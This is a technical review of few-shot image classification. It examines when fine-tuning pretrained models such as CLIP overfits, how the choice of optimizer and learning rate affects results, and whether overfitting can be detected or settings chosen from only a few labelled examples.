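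In *EfficientFSL*, Liao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that even adapters and LoRA risk overfitting because they alter the features inside the network. Their method freezes the backbone and trains a separate module on the features from its intermediate layers. However, this module appears to learn from the benchmark's training classes, so its good results are weak evidence of how well weights can be fitted to five photographs.

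Training fewer weights also saves memory. Mrabah and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of CLIP with the Adam optimizer needs 1,872 MiB for weights, gradients and the optimizer's records, compared with about 476 MiB for rank-2 LoRA. A program that handles hundreds of tasks can store one small LoRA file for each instead of a full copy of the network. But LoRA took 19 minutes to train on one large dataset, hardly faster than the 21 minutes for full fine-tuning, because every image still has to pass through the whole network in both directions. Training a classifier on frozen features took 2 minutes.

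Some recent results that seem to confirm the old view may instead come from too little training. In *FAAST*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder with five examples per class. It classified 13.3% of test images correctly on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.9% on 20 classes from miniImageNet, where guessing would give 10% and 5%. A linear classifier on the frozen features scored 71.9% and 84.5%. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but they list a warm-up of 500 steps, during which the learning rate (the number that sets the size of each step) rises gradually from near zero. With batches of 16 images and 30 passes through the data, 50 images give about 120 steps and 100 images about 210. If they used the same settings for the few-shot tests, training ended before the warm-up did. The new classifier's random weights may then have barely changed,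 which would also leave accuracy close to chance. Accuracy on the support set would show whether the network overfitted, since an overfitted network gets those images right.

The number of trainable weights is a poor predictor of overfitting, since even a new linear head on a frozen backbone can fit five photographs with any labels.

### When frozen features are not enough

Freezing has a risk of its own, since a new head can't recover a feature, such as leg color, that the backbone has discarded.

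Yu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured both risks in one experiment in *When Few-Shot Learning Meets Video Object Detection*. The task was to find and label objects in videos, given one to three labeled videos of each new class. They split the 30 classes of a standard video dataset into 25 base classes and 5 novel ones, in three ways. They pretrained one detector on a strong base dataset, with all the base-class videos plus extra still images, and another on a weak one, with only the videos that showed a single object.

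They then adapted each detector in three ways: fine-tuning everything at once, freezing the feature extractor and training only the final detection layers, and freezing it at first, then unfreezing it once those layers had converged. The table gives average precision on the novel classes, a score out of 100 for finding objects and labeling them correctly.

| Base data | Adaptation | 1 video per class | 2 videos | 3 videos |
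|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fine-tune everything | 17.9 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
| Weak | Freeze | 17.0 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| Weak | Freeze, then unfreeze | 20.1 | 32.1 | 37.3 |
| Strong | Fine-tune everything | 24.3 | 40.0 | 46.4 |
| Strong | Freeze | 38.1 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Strong | Freeze, then unfreeze | 36.7 | 48.7 | 51.4 |

Freezing beat full fine-tuning by 14 points with strong base data and one training video, but lost by 8 points with weak base data and three videos. Yu and colleagues call the two problems insufficiency, where the base data didn't teach the features that new classes need, and overfitting, where the few new videos distort good features. More videos reduce both problems when the feature extractor can change, which is why unfreezing looks better in every row as the number of videos increases. The test set had only three videos per class, but the pattern held on average over three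 splits and five random draws of the training videos.

Results on still images fit the same explanation. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped much more after pretraining on a different domain than after pretraining on the target domain. The FewTrans benchmark shows the same pattern across target datasets. Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP's image encoder in nine ways, without using the class names. The table gives the average accuracy over all ten datasets and the accuracy on four of them. Visual prompts go into the image encoder, and TSA adds small task-specific adapters.

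| Method | Average | Flowers | Drawings | Satellite images | Plant diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen backbone | 77.2% | 95.5% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 75.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0% | 95.9% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| LoRA | 81.2% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Visual prompts | 82.1% | 97.0% | 78.2% | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| TSA | 82.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 86.2% |

Models with a frozen backbone scored 3.8 points lower on average than fully fine-tuned ones. The gap was only 0.4 points on flowers, which CLIP's image encoder already separates well, but about 8 points on simple line drawings and diseased leaves. A bird classifier with a strong backbone would probably be closer to the flowers result, since birds are common in pretraining images, although distinguishing two species that differ in one small detail could still require new features.

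### How fine-tuning can damage good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain how fine-tuning can make a network worse on new inputs even as it fits the training examples. The damage begins with the head, which usually starts with random weights. While the head is still wrong, its errors also change the backbone, but only for the kinds of input that appear in the training set.

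A network with three weights shows this. Suppose the backbone measures a bird's beak and wing and gives each a weight of 1, which is exactly right. The head multiplies their sum by a single weight *v*, so the prediction is

$$v \times (1 \times \text{beak} + 1 \times \text{wing})$$

and the correct value of *v* is 1. The only training example has beak = 1, wing = 0 and the label 1. If the backbone is frozen, training sets *v* to 1, and the network is then right about every bird.

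Now suppose that *v* starts at 2 and all three weights can change. The prediction is too high, so training lowers both *v* and the beak weight until their product is 1. With small steps, the difference between their squares stays at 3, so *v* ends at 1.82 and the beak weight at 0.55. The wing weight stays at 1 because the training example has wing = 0. The model now fits that example exactly, but it predicts 1.82 instead of 1 for a new bird with beak = 0 and wing = 1. Training the head alone first would have avoided this, since *v* would reach 1 and leave no error to change the backbone.

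Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten cases where the test data differ from the training data. Compared with a linear probe, full fine-tuning was about 2 points better on test data similar to the training data and about 7 points worse on the shifted data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on the similar data and 10 points on the shifted data. These experiments used ordinary training sets rather than a few shots, but Yu and colleagues found the same benefit with one to three videos when they froze the network first and then unfroze it. With strong base data and one video, this method scored 36.7, compared with 24.3 for fine-tuning everything at once.

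The danger therefore depends on where the head starts. In CLIP, the text encoder can turn the class names into a head that already works, so fine-tuning need not start from a random one. For image-only models, Luo and colleagues gave the head its own learning rate. On 1-shot tasks, the best average rate for the head was between 50 and 5,000 times the best rate for the backbone, depending on the dataset, so the head settles before the backbone has changed much. This has much the same effect as training the head first.

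### Full against parameter-efficient fine-tuning

With sensible settings, the choice of fine-tuning method makes little difference. In the image-only comparison above, every method that could change the backbone's features scored between 81.0% and 82.3%, and each average had a margin of error of about 1 point. Full fine-tuning scored slightly lower than the other seven methods.

Luo and colleagues' image-only results do not support their claim that full fine-tuning is consistently better than parameter-efficient methods. They also tested full fine-tuning directly against LoRA on the same 6,000 tasks, and LoRA averaged 77.66% to full fine-tuning's 76.81%. LoRA was ahead on nine of the ten datasets, with a statistically significant difference on four. Full fine-tuning was ahead only on plant diseases, by 0.83 points, which could be chance. The standardized size of the overall difference was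 0.22, which is conventionally considered small. The direct test must have used different settings from the main comparison, where full fine-tuning scored 87.6% on satellite images rather than 69.2%.

The claim holds better when the class names are available. The next table compares methods that use both of CLIP's encoders. KgCoOp adds a penalty to CoOp that keeps the learned vectors near CLIP's original text features, CoCoOp adjusts the vectors to each image, and MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders. The last column, discussed later in this section, gives accuracy on classes from the same dataset for which the model had no examples.

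| Method | Classes with examples | Classes without examples |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (zero-shot) | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| CoOp | 80.1% | 66.8% |
| MaPLe | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 68.7% |
| CoCoOp | 81.5% | 64.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, both encoders | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, image encoder only | 82.9% | 70.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, text encoder only | 83.8% | 71.2% |

On classes with training examples, full fine-tuning beat the best specialized method by 1.2 points and CoOp by 2.6. The best version retrained only the text encoder, and its advantage came mainly from datasets with rare class names, such as the fungi. These scores combine the predictions of models trained with several learning rates and training lengths, which somewhat lowers the accuracy of methods that work well only in a narrow range of settings. That may be part of why simple fine-tuning did well.

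### Why the optimizer matters

Mrabah and colleagues think many of the earlier failures of full fine-tuning came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They fine-tuned nearly all of CLIP's weights on 11 datasets, with three sizes of CLIP and between 1 and 16 examples per class. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, with Adam, the more common choice for transformers.

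SGD and Adam both ran for 30 passes through the support set with a learning rate of 0.0001. Without adaptation, CLIP's accuracy with ViT-B/16 was 64.1%. With one example per class, SGD raised it to 72.8% and Adam lowered it to 10.3%. With 16 examples per class, SGD reached 83.0% and Adam 31.1%. Adding weight decay to Adam did not help at any of the three strengths tested.

The two optimizers use the gradient differently. Write *g* for the gradient of one weight, which measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes, and η for the learning rate. SGD changes the weight in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other:

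$$\text{SGD: } \Delta w = -\eta\, g, \qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Suppose η is 0.0001 and two weights have gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001. SGD changes them by 0.000001 and 0.00000001. On Adam's first step, after its standard correction for having seen only one gradient, *m* equals *g* and the square root of *v* equals the size of *g*. Their ratio is therefore 1 or −1 for every weight, so Adam changes both weights by 0.0001, which is 100 times as much as SGD for the first and 10,000 times as much for the second.

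With one example per class, Adam's first step over the whole network was 82 times as long as SGD's on satellite images, 126 times as long on textures and 213 times as long on pets. After such a step, CLIP has lost much of what it learned in pretraining.

Mrabah and colleagues then reduced Adam's learning rate by a constant factor so that its first step was exactly as long as SGD's, kept that rate for the rest of training, and changed nothing else. Averaged over six datasets and all five numbers of examples, Adam's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD. On SigLIP, another model pretrained on images and text, the same change raised Adam's accuracy from 38.9% to 76.6%, compared with 76.3% for SGD.

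Ordinary adjustments to Adam's learning rate worked equally well. The next table gives average accuracy over six datasets with 1, 4 and 16 examples per class.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, 0.0001 | 74.6% |
| Adam, 0.0001 | 15.0% |
| Adam, 0.00001 | 68.4% |
| Adam, 0.000001 | 76.1% |
| Adam, 0.0000001 | 69.3% |
| Adam, 0.0001, short warm-up, then gradual decrease | 76.3% |

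They attribute the oversized steps to a bad estimate of *v* from the tiny support set. If *v* is too small, Adam divides by too small a number and the step is too long. With one example per class, *v* was smaller on the support set than on the full training data in all six cases they checked, and the resulting Adam-style step was about three times as long.

Other results in the same study suggest that the support set is only a small part of the problem. A factor of three is far short of 82 or 213. Adam's first step also has the same length whatever the data, because every weight moves by the learning rate. For CLIP, that length is the rate of 0.0001 times the square root of 123 million weights, or about 1.1. In Mrabah and colleagues' later tests, the first step was on average between 139 and 151 times as long as SGD's for every number of examples from 1 to 16. When they measured *v* on the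 one-shot and full data with equally large batches, the one-shot value was typically 26% larger, not smaller. The individual entries of *v* did match the full data better as the number of examples grew, so a bad estimate may still matter later in training. But the simplest reading is that a rate of 0.0001 is much too high for fine-tuning CLIP with Adam.

This also reconciles the study with FewTrans, in which Luo and colleagues used Adam successfully. On 1-shot tasks with DINOv2-small, the best backbone learning rates for Adam were between 0.000001 and 0.00002, 5 to 100 times smaller than 0.0001. A block of CLIP's image encoder has about 7.1 million weights, so one Adam step at 0.0001 moves it by about 0.27. In FewTrans, full fine-tuning moved each block by only 0.01 to 0.07 over all of training. The collapsed networks moved at least about four times as far in their first step as the successful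 ones did in total.

Mrabah and colleagues also report that SGD beat LoRA, CoOp and other parameter-efficient methods at every number of examples, with all three sizes of CLIP. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between optimizers, because they ran each method with one fixed setting. LoRA, for example, used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. That may have been a reasonable choice, since LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but one setting isn't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the method. FewTrans gave each method its own range of learning rates and found that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

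### Does staying close to the pretrained weights prevent overfitting?

Both studies attribute the success of full fine-tuning to how little it changes the network. Luo and colleagues argue that a pretrained network sits in a broad, flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. They suggest that many tiny adjustments keep the network in this region, while larger ones may push it into a narrow valley that fits only the support set. Mrabah and colleagues found that SGD moved CLIP's weights by at most about 1/8,000 of their total length.

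LoRA is the clearest counterexample to the idea that moving further from the pretrained weights causes overfitting. In FewTrans, it changed each block by 0.4 to 1.0, at least six times as much as full fine-tuning did, yet it was slightly more accurate.

Distance in weights is also a poor measure of how much a network's behavior changes. Luo and colleagues used a similarity score to compare the features before and after adaptation. In the last few layers, full fine-tuning changed the features more than LoRA did, even though it changed the weights less. A change to a weight matrix affects the features only if the layer's inputs vary in the matching directions, so a large change in other directions may do almost nothing. LoRA starts from a random matrix, so much of its change is probably in those other directions.

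Even small changes to the weights can cause overfitting. Mrabah and colleagues tracked the loss while training with SGD on one example per class from a texture dataset. After ten passes, the loss on the support set was 0.31, and the loss on the full training data, most of which the network hadn't seen, was at its lowest, 1.70. After 30 passes, the support loss had fallen to 0.03, but the loss on the full data had risen to 1.78, though the weights had moved by only about one part in 8,000. On satellite images and pets, the loss on the full data was still falling after 30 passes.

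The old fear of overfitting was partly justified, because accuracy can fall when training runs much longer. With one example per class on six datasets, SGD with a learning rate of 0.0001 averaged 78.8% accuracy after 30 passes through the examples and 74.0% after 300. CLIP scores about 76.9% on these datasets without any adaptation, so the longer training made it worse than no training. Adam with a learning rate of 0.000001 also fell, from 79.7% to 73.3%, while SGD at 0.00001 stayed at about 80% throughout. A smaller learning rate delays overfitting but can't prevent it if training goes on long enough.

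Fine-tuning on different photographs of the same classes moves the weights in partly the same direction, and this shared part of the change is probably what helps on new images. The rest is specific to each support set. When Mrabah and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on different support sets from the same dataset, the final networks were 1.05 to 1.20 times as far from one another as from the starting point. This ratio would be 0 if the support sets had all moved the weights in the same direction, and about 1.41 if the directions had been unrelated. Early in training, the gradient from the support set pointed in roughly the same direction as the gradient from the full data, especially in the text encoder. Later the two became almost unrelated, and on textures they sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

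Early stopping and small steps therefore help because they keep the useful early part of training and leave out most of the rest. This explanation fits the evidence better than one based only on how far the weights move from their pretrained values. It also applies to LoRA, which can change the weights a lot while changing the features only moderately.

The two studies found different layers changing most. In FewTrans, the last four of the twelve blocks changed most and the first five hardly changed. Mrabah and colleagues, using SGD, found the largest changes in the middle blocks of the image encoder and the first block of the text encoder. The optimizers differ, and Adam's steps don't shrink where gradients are small, so the comparison doesn't show which layers would be best to freeze.

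### Accuracy on classes without examples

A model like CLIP can classify images of any class that has a name, so adapting it to some classes may make it worse at classifying others. The bird program might have photographs of five species and still need to recognize a sixth from its name. To test this, Luo and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the classes in each dataset, adapted CLIP to tasks made from the remaining classes, and tested it on the ones they had set aside.

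All six specialized methods scored below the 69.3% that CLIP reached with no adaptation. The gap ranged from 0.6 points for KgCoOp, which is within the margin of error, to 4.9 for CoCoOp. CoOp's largest drop was on aircraft, from 61.5% to 46.2%, probably because it learns vectors that suit the class names it trained with and then uses the same vectors with unfamiliar names.

Full fine-tuning of both encoders scored 71.3%, about 2 points above CLIP without adaptation. About half of that gain came from plant diseases, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 68.9%. Examples of some leaf diseases evidently helped the network recognize others from their names. On flowers, fungi and sketches, the gain was 0.3 points or less. In these tests, full fine-tuning did little harm to the other classes but rarely helped them much.

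Earlier papers on prompt methods reported gains on unseen classes. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the older benchmarks, which include many easy tasks. Papers on new prompt methods still report gains. In *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) agree that ordinary prompt tuning overfits. They still prefer to keep the backbone frozen, arguing that full fine-tuning may damage the structure of the pretrained features.

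Learned prompts can change a network's features even when its weights are frozen, because they change what every later layer computes. With few labels, training can favor prompts that pick up a background or texture shared by the support images. One way to detect this drift is to find the main directions in which CLIP's original features vary and measure how much of the adapted features lies outside them.

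The remedy has two parts. First, a penalty encourages the adapted features to point in the same direction as the original ones or, for text, as those of class descriptions written by a language model. Second, the classifier uses the average of the original and adapted features, both scaled to the same length. This halves the angle by which the prompts turn a feature, for example from 40 degrees to 20.

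Yang and colleagues report higher average accuracy than their baselines on unseen classes, ordinary few-shot tasks, other datasets and shifted versions of the same data. The strong baselines they name are other prompt methods, so the results are evidence that limiting drift improves prompt tuning. Finding out whether such a method also beats full fine-tuning with a carefully chosen learning rate would require comparing the two on the same tasks, with each tuned over its own range of settings.

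## Can overfitting be detected with so few labels?

A few labels can show that a model has failed badly, but they can't measure its accuracy to within a few points or reliably pick the better of two similar models. Researchers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some labeled examples out of training, as a validation set, and stopping training or changing the settings when accuracy on that set drops. *Few-shot classification in Named Entity Recognition Task* (2018), which deals with finding names and dates in text, explains that this fails in few-shot learning because a large validation set would be better used for training, and ten examples are too few to give a reliable score.

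Overfitting is hard to detect with so few labels mostly because accuracy measured on a few photographs is imprecise. If the bird program is right 66% of the time, its score on *n* new photographs has a standard deviation of √(0.66 × 0.34/*n*), which is 15 percentage points for ten photographs. Measuring its accuracy to within 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 2,200 photographs.

### Cross-validation on a single task

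Cross-validation uses every label for both training and testing. It splits the support set into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been tested once. This can't be done with one example per class, because leaving out a photograph leaves no example of its species to train on. With five examples per class and five parts, each round trains on only four per class, so the settings that do best in cross-validation may not be the best ones for training on all five.

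In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) estimated the accuracy of five few-shot methods on individual 5-way 5-shot tasks using only the support set, then compared the estimates with accuracy on a much larger query set. Five-fold cross-validation was usually the best estimator, but for ProtoNet on miniImageNet it was still off by an average of 9.0 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for holding out a single group of examples. On miniImageNet, every combination of method and estimator had at least a 50% chance of being off by more than 10 points.

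Counting noise accounts for most of these errors. At 66% accuracy, a score based on 25 photographs is off by about 7.6 points on average, and one based on five photographs by about 17. Splitting the support set more cleverly can't remove this noise. If Shimabucoro and colleagues used the usual 600 episodes, their margin of error implies that always guessing ProtoNet's average accuracy of 66% would have been off by only about 7 points, a smaller error than cross-validation on the task itself produced.

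Leaving out one photograph at a time can give a much worse estimate of accuracy. The photograph's own class then has four training examples while the others have five, so every test photograph comes from the smallest class. Shimabucoro and colleagues think this imbalance explains why the method estimated MAML's accuracy on CIFAR-FS at 16.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing, when it was really 69.5%.

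Choosing between models requires only the right order, not exact scores. But the estimated rankings of the five methods had a correlation of at most about 0.4 with the true rankings. The table shows what happened when Shimabucoro and colleagues used the estimates to choose a method for each task.

| How the method was chosen | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet | Meta-Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method for every task (best of the five) | 72.1% | 66.1% | 59.4% |
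| Best estimator, separately for each task | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Query labels, separately for each task | 80.1% | 71.4% | 63.5% |

On two of the three benchmarks, choosing a method separately for each task did worse than using one good method throughout. The last row suggests that better selection could gain 4 to 8 points, but this overstates the possible gain because the best method is chosen using the same labels that determine the score.

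### How much the settings matter

Poor estimates do little harm when all reasonable settings give similar results, but Luo and colleagues found in the FewTrans study that this depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned DINOv2-small on ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which the choice of support images alone can change accuracy by more than 30 points, and searched for the best settings for each task. The best learning rate for the backbone ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005, a 25-fold difference. The best rate for the head varied 20-fold, and the best number of passes through the support set ranged from 15 to 40.

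On a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings. When either learning rate was too high, accuracy varied irregularly and often fell by half or more. The number of passes mattered less, changing accuracy by about 10 points near the best settings.

The best settings can differ between tasks even when the choice matters little, because several settings may do almost equally well. On aircraft photographs, nine combinations of settings averaged between 60.5% and 61.9% over 50 tasks. On EuroSAT, nine combinations averaged between 42.5% and 71.0%, so the choice mattered much more there.

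Borrowing settings from another dataset is also risky, because the backbone learning rate that worked best on average differed up to 20-fold between datasets. The best number of training passes ranged from 10 for frames from human action videos to 50 for plant diseases. Choosing settings by five-fold cross-validation gave lower accuracy than using the settings that worked best on average for the dataset, especially with few examples per class.

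### Averaging over settings instead of choosing

Luo and colleagues propose not choosing at all. Their method, the hyperparameter ensemble, trains a separate copy of the network with each of many settings and averages the copies' predictions:

1. Find the settings that work best on average on a different, held-out dataset.
2. Build a grid around them. For each learning rate, use the best value, five times that value and one fifth of it. For the number of passes, add 10 to the best value and also use one third and two thirds of the result. If the best value is 20, the grid contains 10, 20 and 30.
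3. Fine-tune one copy of the network on the support set with each combination. A model with separate learning rates for backbone and head needs 27 copies.
4. For a new image, average the scores that the copies give each class, and pick the class with the highest average.

The table gives average accuracy over 50 one-shot tasks from each of two datasets, again with DINOv2-small.

| Settings | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
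|---|---|---|
| Worst of the nine | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Average of the nine | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Best of the nine | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Ensemble over learning rates | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Ensemble over learning rates and passes | 70.7% | 63.3% |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble came within a percentage point of the best single setting, even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. The badly trained models probably make scattered mistakes, while the good ones mostly predict the same class. On aircraft, where no setting was bad, the ensemble beat all nine.

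The drawback is computing time. On one older graphics card, full fine-tuning on 600 tasks took 13.3 hours, or about 80 seconds per task, and LoRA took 5.5 hours. The copies can train one after another, so the method needs no more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. But after training, each new photograph must pass through every copy, which matters more to someone who uses the bird program every day than to someone running a benchmark.

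Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that averaging scores performs nearly as well as the best setting in general. The grid also has to include settings that work. Accuracy on all ten FewTrans datasets stayed stable when they spaced the learning rates 3, 5 or 10 times apart, but they still used labeled data from another dataset to choose the center of the grid. The ensemble doesn't estimate its own accuracy, so a user can't tell whether it is 70% or 50% accurate on a given set of satellite images.

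### Scores that depend on hidden labels

Researchers behind many published few-shot scores avoid these difficulties by using labels that a real few-shot learner wouldn't have. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. The model trains on a few examples, but the researchers choose its settings using a much larger labeled set. In "true" few-shot learning, the same few examples have to be used for both training and choosing settings.

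They tested the difference on language models that complete factual statements after seeing five examples. The models' weights didn't change, so the only choice was the wording of the prompt, the text that the model continues. They had an average of about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, and chose among them with cross-validation and with minimum description length, a related method that scores each example using only the examples before it.

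The wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen wording only about 56% of the time, and about 27% of the time it lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not clearly improve the results. The gap to the best wording is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Perez and colleagues picked the best wording by its score on the test examples.

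The same problem can change which method appears to be ahead. ADAPET, a way of fine-tuning a language model on 32 examples, once led a benchmark of eight language tasks. It averaged 77.2% with the best of 16 settings, chosen using validation labels. When the setting was chosen by cross-validation instead, it averaged 73.0%, slightly below the 73.9% expected from a random choice. Two earlier methods, PET and iPET, had published scores of 74.1% and 76.8%, so ADAPET's lead over either was smaller than the 4.2 points it gained from using validation labels. The earlier scores may also have benefited from extra labels, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best.

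Even zero-shot results can depend on labels. Perez and colleagues found from CLIP's public code that its developers had used ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images to tune the prompts and class names. The developers reported a gain of about 5 points from tuning the prompts alone.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labeled example that influenced any decision. By that rule, a method that trains on 16 examples per class and tunes on another 16 is a 32-shot method, as *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) also argues. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to methods that adapt CLIP. Some of these methods use up to four validation images per class, so the paper argues that, in a comparison, a method without validation should get those images for training.

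Large validation sets are still in use. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines predictions from several layers of a frozen CLIP model, using labeled validation images to decide how much weight each layer gets. In its 4-shot test on EuroSAT, the method learned from 40 labeled images and chose its settings with 5,400. It beat a baseline that uses only the final layer by 5.3 points with one backbone and 6.7 with another. With four validation images per class, the gains dropped to 3.3 and 4.9. With one per class, the selection procedure fell back to the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

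Extra labels may be more useful for training than for validation. Across ten datasets with a third backbone, Ye and colleagues report that the baseline's accuracy rose from 72.3% with four examples per class to 75.9% with eight. Their method added 1.8 points at four examples, about half the gain from doubling the examples. Someone with four spare photographs per species would probably gain more by training on them than by using them to choose between the two methods.

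### When the support set is enough

Cross-validation works better when there is only one number to choose and many classes to check it on. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that use a single number to mix two prototypes for each class, one from CLIP's text features for the class name and one from the average of the support images. Some similar methods have set their mixing weights with validation or even test labels.

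Li and colleagues instead tried 101 values of the mix. For each value, they classified every support image after leaving it out of its own class average, and they kept the value that classified the most images correctly. The chosen mix came within 0.9 points of the best one found with the test labels. This method needs at least two examples per class.

The result is consistent with the earlier failures. These tasks used all the classes of a dataset, so a dataset with 100 classes and four examples of each gives 400 checks, compared with 25 in a 5-way 5-shot task. The features also stay frozen, so leaving out an image slightly changes one average instead of altering a whole training run. The choice was noisiest on EuroSAT with two examples per class, which gives only 20 checks. Choosing a separate mix for each class did worse in every case tested.

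Using a better kind of classifier mattered more than choosing the mix well. CLAP and LP++, two versions of the linear probe that need no validation labels, scored on average 1.9 and 1.5 points higher than the mix tuned on the test set. When labels are scarce, a method that works without careful tuning is more useful than one that is slightly better at its best setting.

Other results are consistent with this. When Shimabucoro and colleagues used cross-validation to set only the strength of the penalty on large weights in a linear classifier, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.8 on miniImageNet, but fell by 0.9 on Meta-Album. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) reports that choosing settings by cross-validation, with as few as four labeled examples in total, mostly lowered accuracy by less than 10% compared with using a large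 validation set. The paper describes this as promising, but a loss close to 10% would be larger than most differences between fine-tuning methods.

Images retrieved from outside collections may also serve as validation data. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) used such images to choose learning rates by validation score, and the chosen rates fell within the range that worked well on the test data.

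### Predicting accuracy from the features

Another approach is to look at how the support images lie in feature space. Classes that nearly overlap should be a warning sign, even if every support image is classified correctly.

Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, first measured how much accuracy varies between tasks. Using one pretrained wide ResNet, they drew 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, and accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The standard deviation was 2.0 points when only the support images changed, and 4.4 when the classes changed but each class kept the same images. So with five examples per class, difficulty depended mainly on which classes were in the task. The support images had a much larger effect on EuroSAT because those tasks had only one example per class, so there were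 no other examples to offset an unusual photograph.

They then tested two warning signs that need only the support set. The first is the loss that remains after training a linear head for a fixed number of steps, since classes that are harder to separate take longer to fit. The second compares how similar images are within a class and between classes. Both tracked accuracy with five examples per class, the training loss more closely, but the link was much weaker with one example.

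Even with five examples, the training loss was hard to use in practice. Bontonou and colleagues used tasks from ten classes to find the loss above which a task was likely to score below 80%. This cutoff flagged 81% of the hard tasks, but also 29% of the easy ones. On tasks from ten other classes, it flagged only 45% of the hard tasks. The bird program would face the same problem, since a cutoff found on other species might not suit the new ones.

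Unlabeled photographs helped more. With 30 unlabeled query images per class, the classifier's average confidence in its predictions differed from its true accuracy by 2.4 points on average, while always guessing the average accuracy was off by 4.1 points. This method works only if the classifier's confidence is realistic, as it was for a lightly trained linear head on frozen features. An overfitted network can be 99% confident but right only 40% of the time, so the method could fail when a warning is most needed.

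Bendou and colleagues predict accuracy by modeling the features. They fit a Gaussian to each class's support features, draw many artificial examples from these Gaussians, and count how many a prototype classifier misclassifies. Before drawing the examples, they subtract the amount by which noise inflates the distances between classes. Without this correction, the predictions were poor.

In tests on 1,000 tasks from each of six datasets, the corrected method predicted accuracy better than leave-one-out cross-validation when there were 10 or fewer examples per class. On tieredImageNet, it was as accurate with 10 examples per class as cross-validation was with 17. It did worse on datasets unlike the base classes and on hard tasks.

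Predicting accuracy from the measured distance between class centers is unreliable on hard tasks, as the earlier Gaussian example shows. With 1,000 features and five examples per class, the true squared distance is 16, but the measured one averages 416. Subtracting the expected noise of 400 gives the right answer on average, but the result has a standard deviation of about 19 and is negative roughly one time in five. Even the exact distance would predict too high an accuracy. It gives 97.7%, which is the accuracy of a classifier that knows the true centers, while a prototype classifier with five examples per class gets 65%. A good backbone reduces both errors by moving the classes apart and reducing the noise. Because the prediction is most reliable when pretraining has already made the task easy, it is least reliable for checking whether a poorly matched backbone has failed.

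## Do the same limits hold for language models and tabular data?

Language models and tabular models face the same basic limits as image models. Many rules can still fit a few examples, and pretraining helps only as far as it covers tasks like the new one. But both kinds of model can learn from examples without changing any weights, which avoids the overfitting that comes from updating them.

A language model is pretrained to predict the next word in general text, so it has no base classes. Tables have no equivalent of general text. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a word means much the same thing in every document, while the same number can mean a chemical property in one table and an electrical one in another. This means a network can't reuse features across tables as it can across kinds of birds.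 Hollmann and Müller's team instead trained their model, TabPFN, on millions of synthetic tables so that it learned a general method for making predictions from a new table.

The frozen features of a language model behave somewhat like those of an image network. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the geometric formula of Sorscher and colleagues to few-shot classification of concepts, using features from different layers of LLaMA-3-8B and from an OpenAI embedding model. The formula also held for these features, though the geometry changed across layers in ways specific to language models.

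### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A language model can learn from examples by fine-tuning or by in-context learning. With in-context learning, the user writes the examples and a new case into the prompt, and the model continues the text. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples can't damage what it learned in pretraining. But the model has to process the examples again for each new question, or store the results of processing them.

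Fine-tuning language models on small datasets gained a reputation for being unreliable with BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. Runs that differed only in their random seed could perform very differently, and some did no better than guessing. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) traced much of the problem to three common practices: using a version of the Adam optimizer without its standard correction for the first steps, keeping top layers that had specialized in the pretraining task, and training for too few steps.

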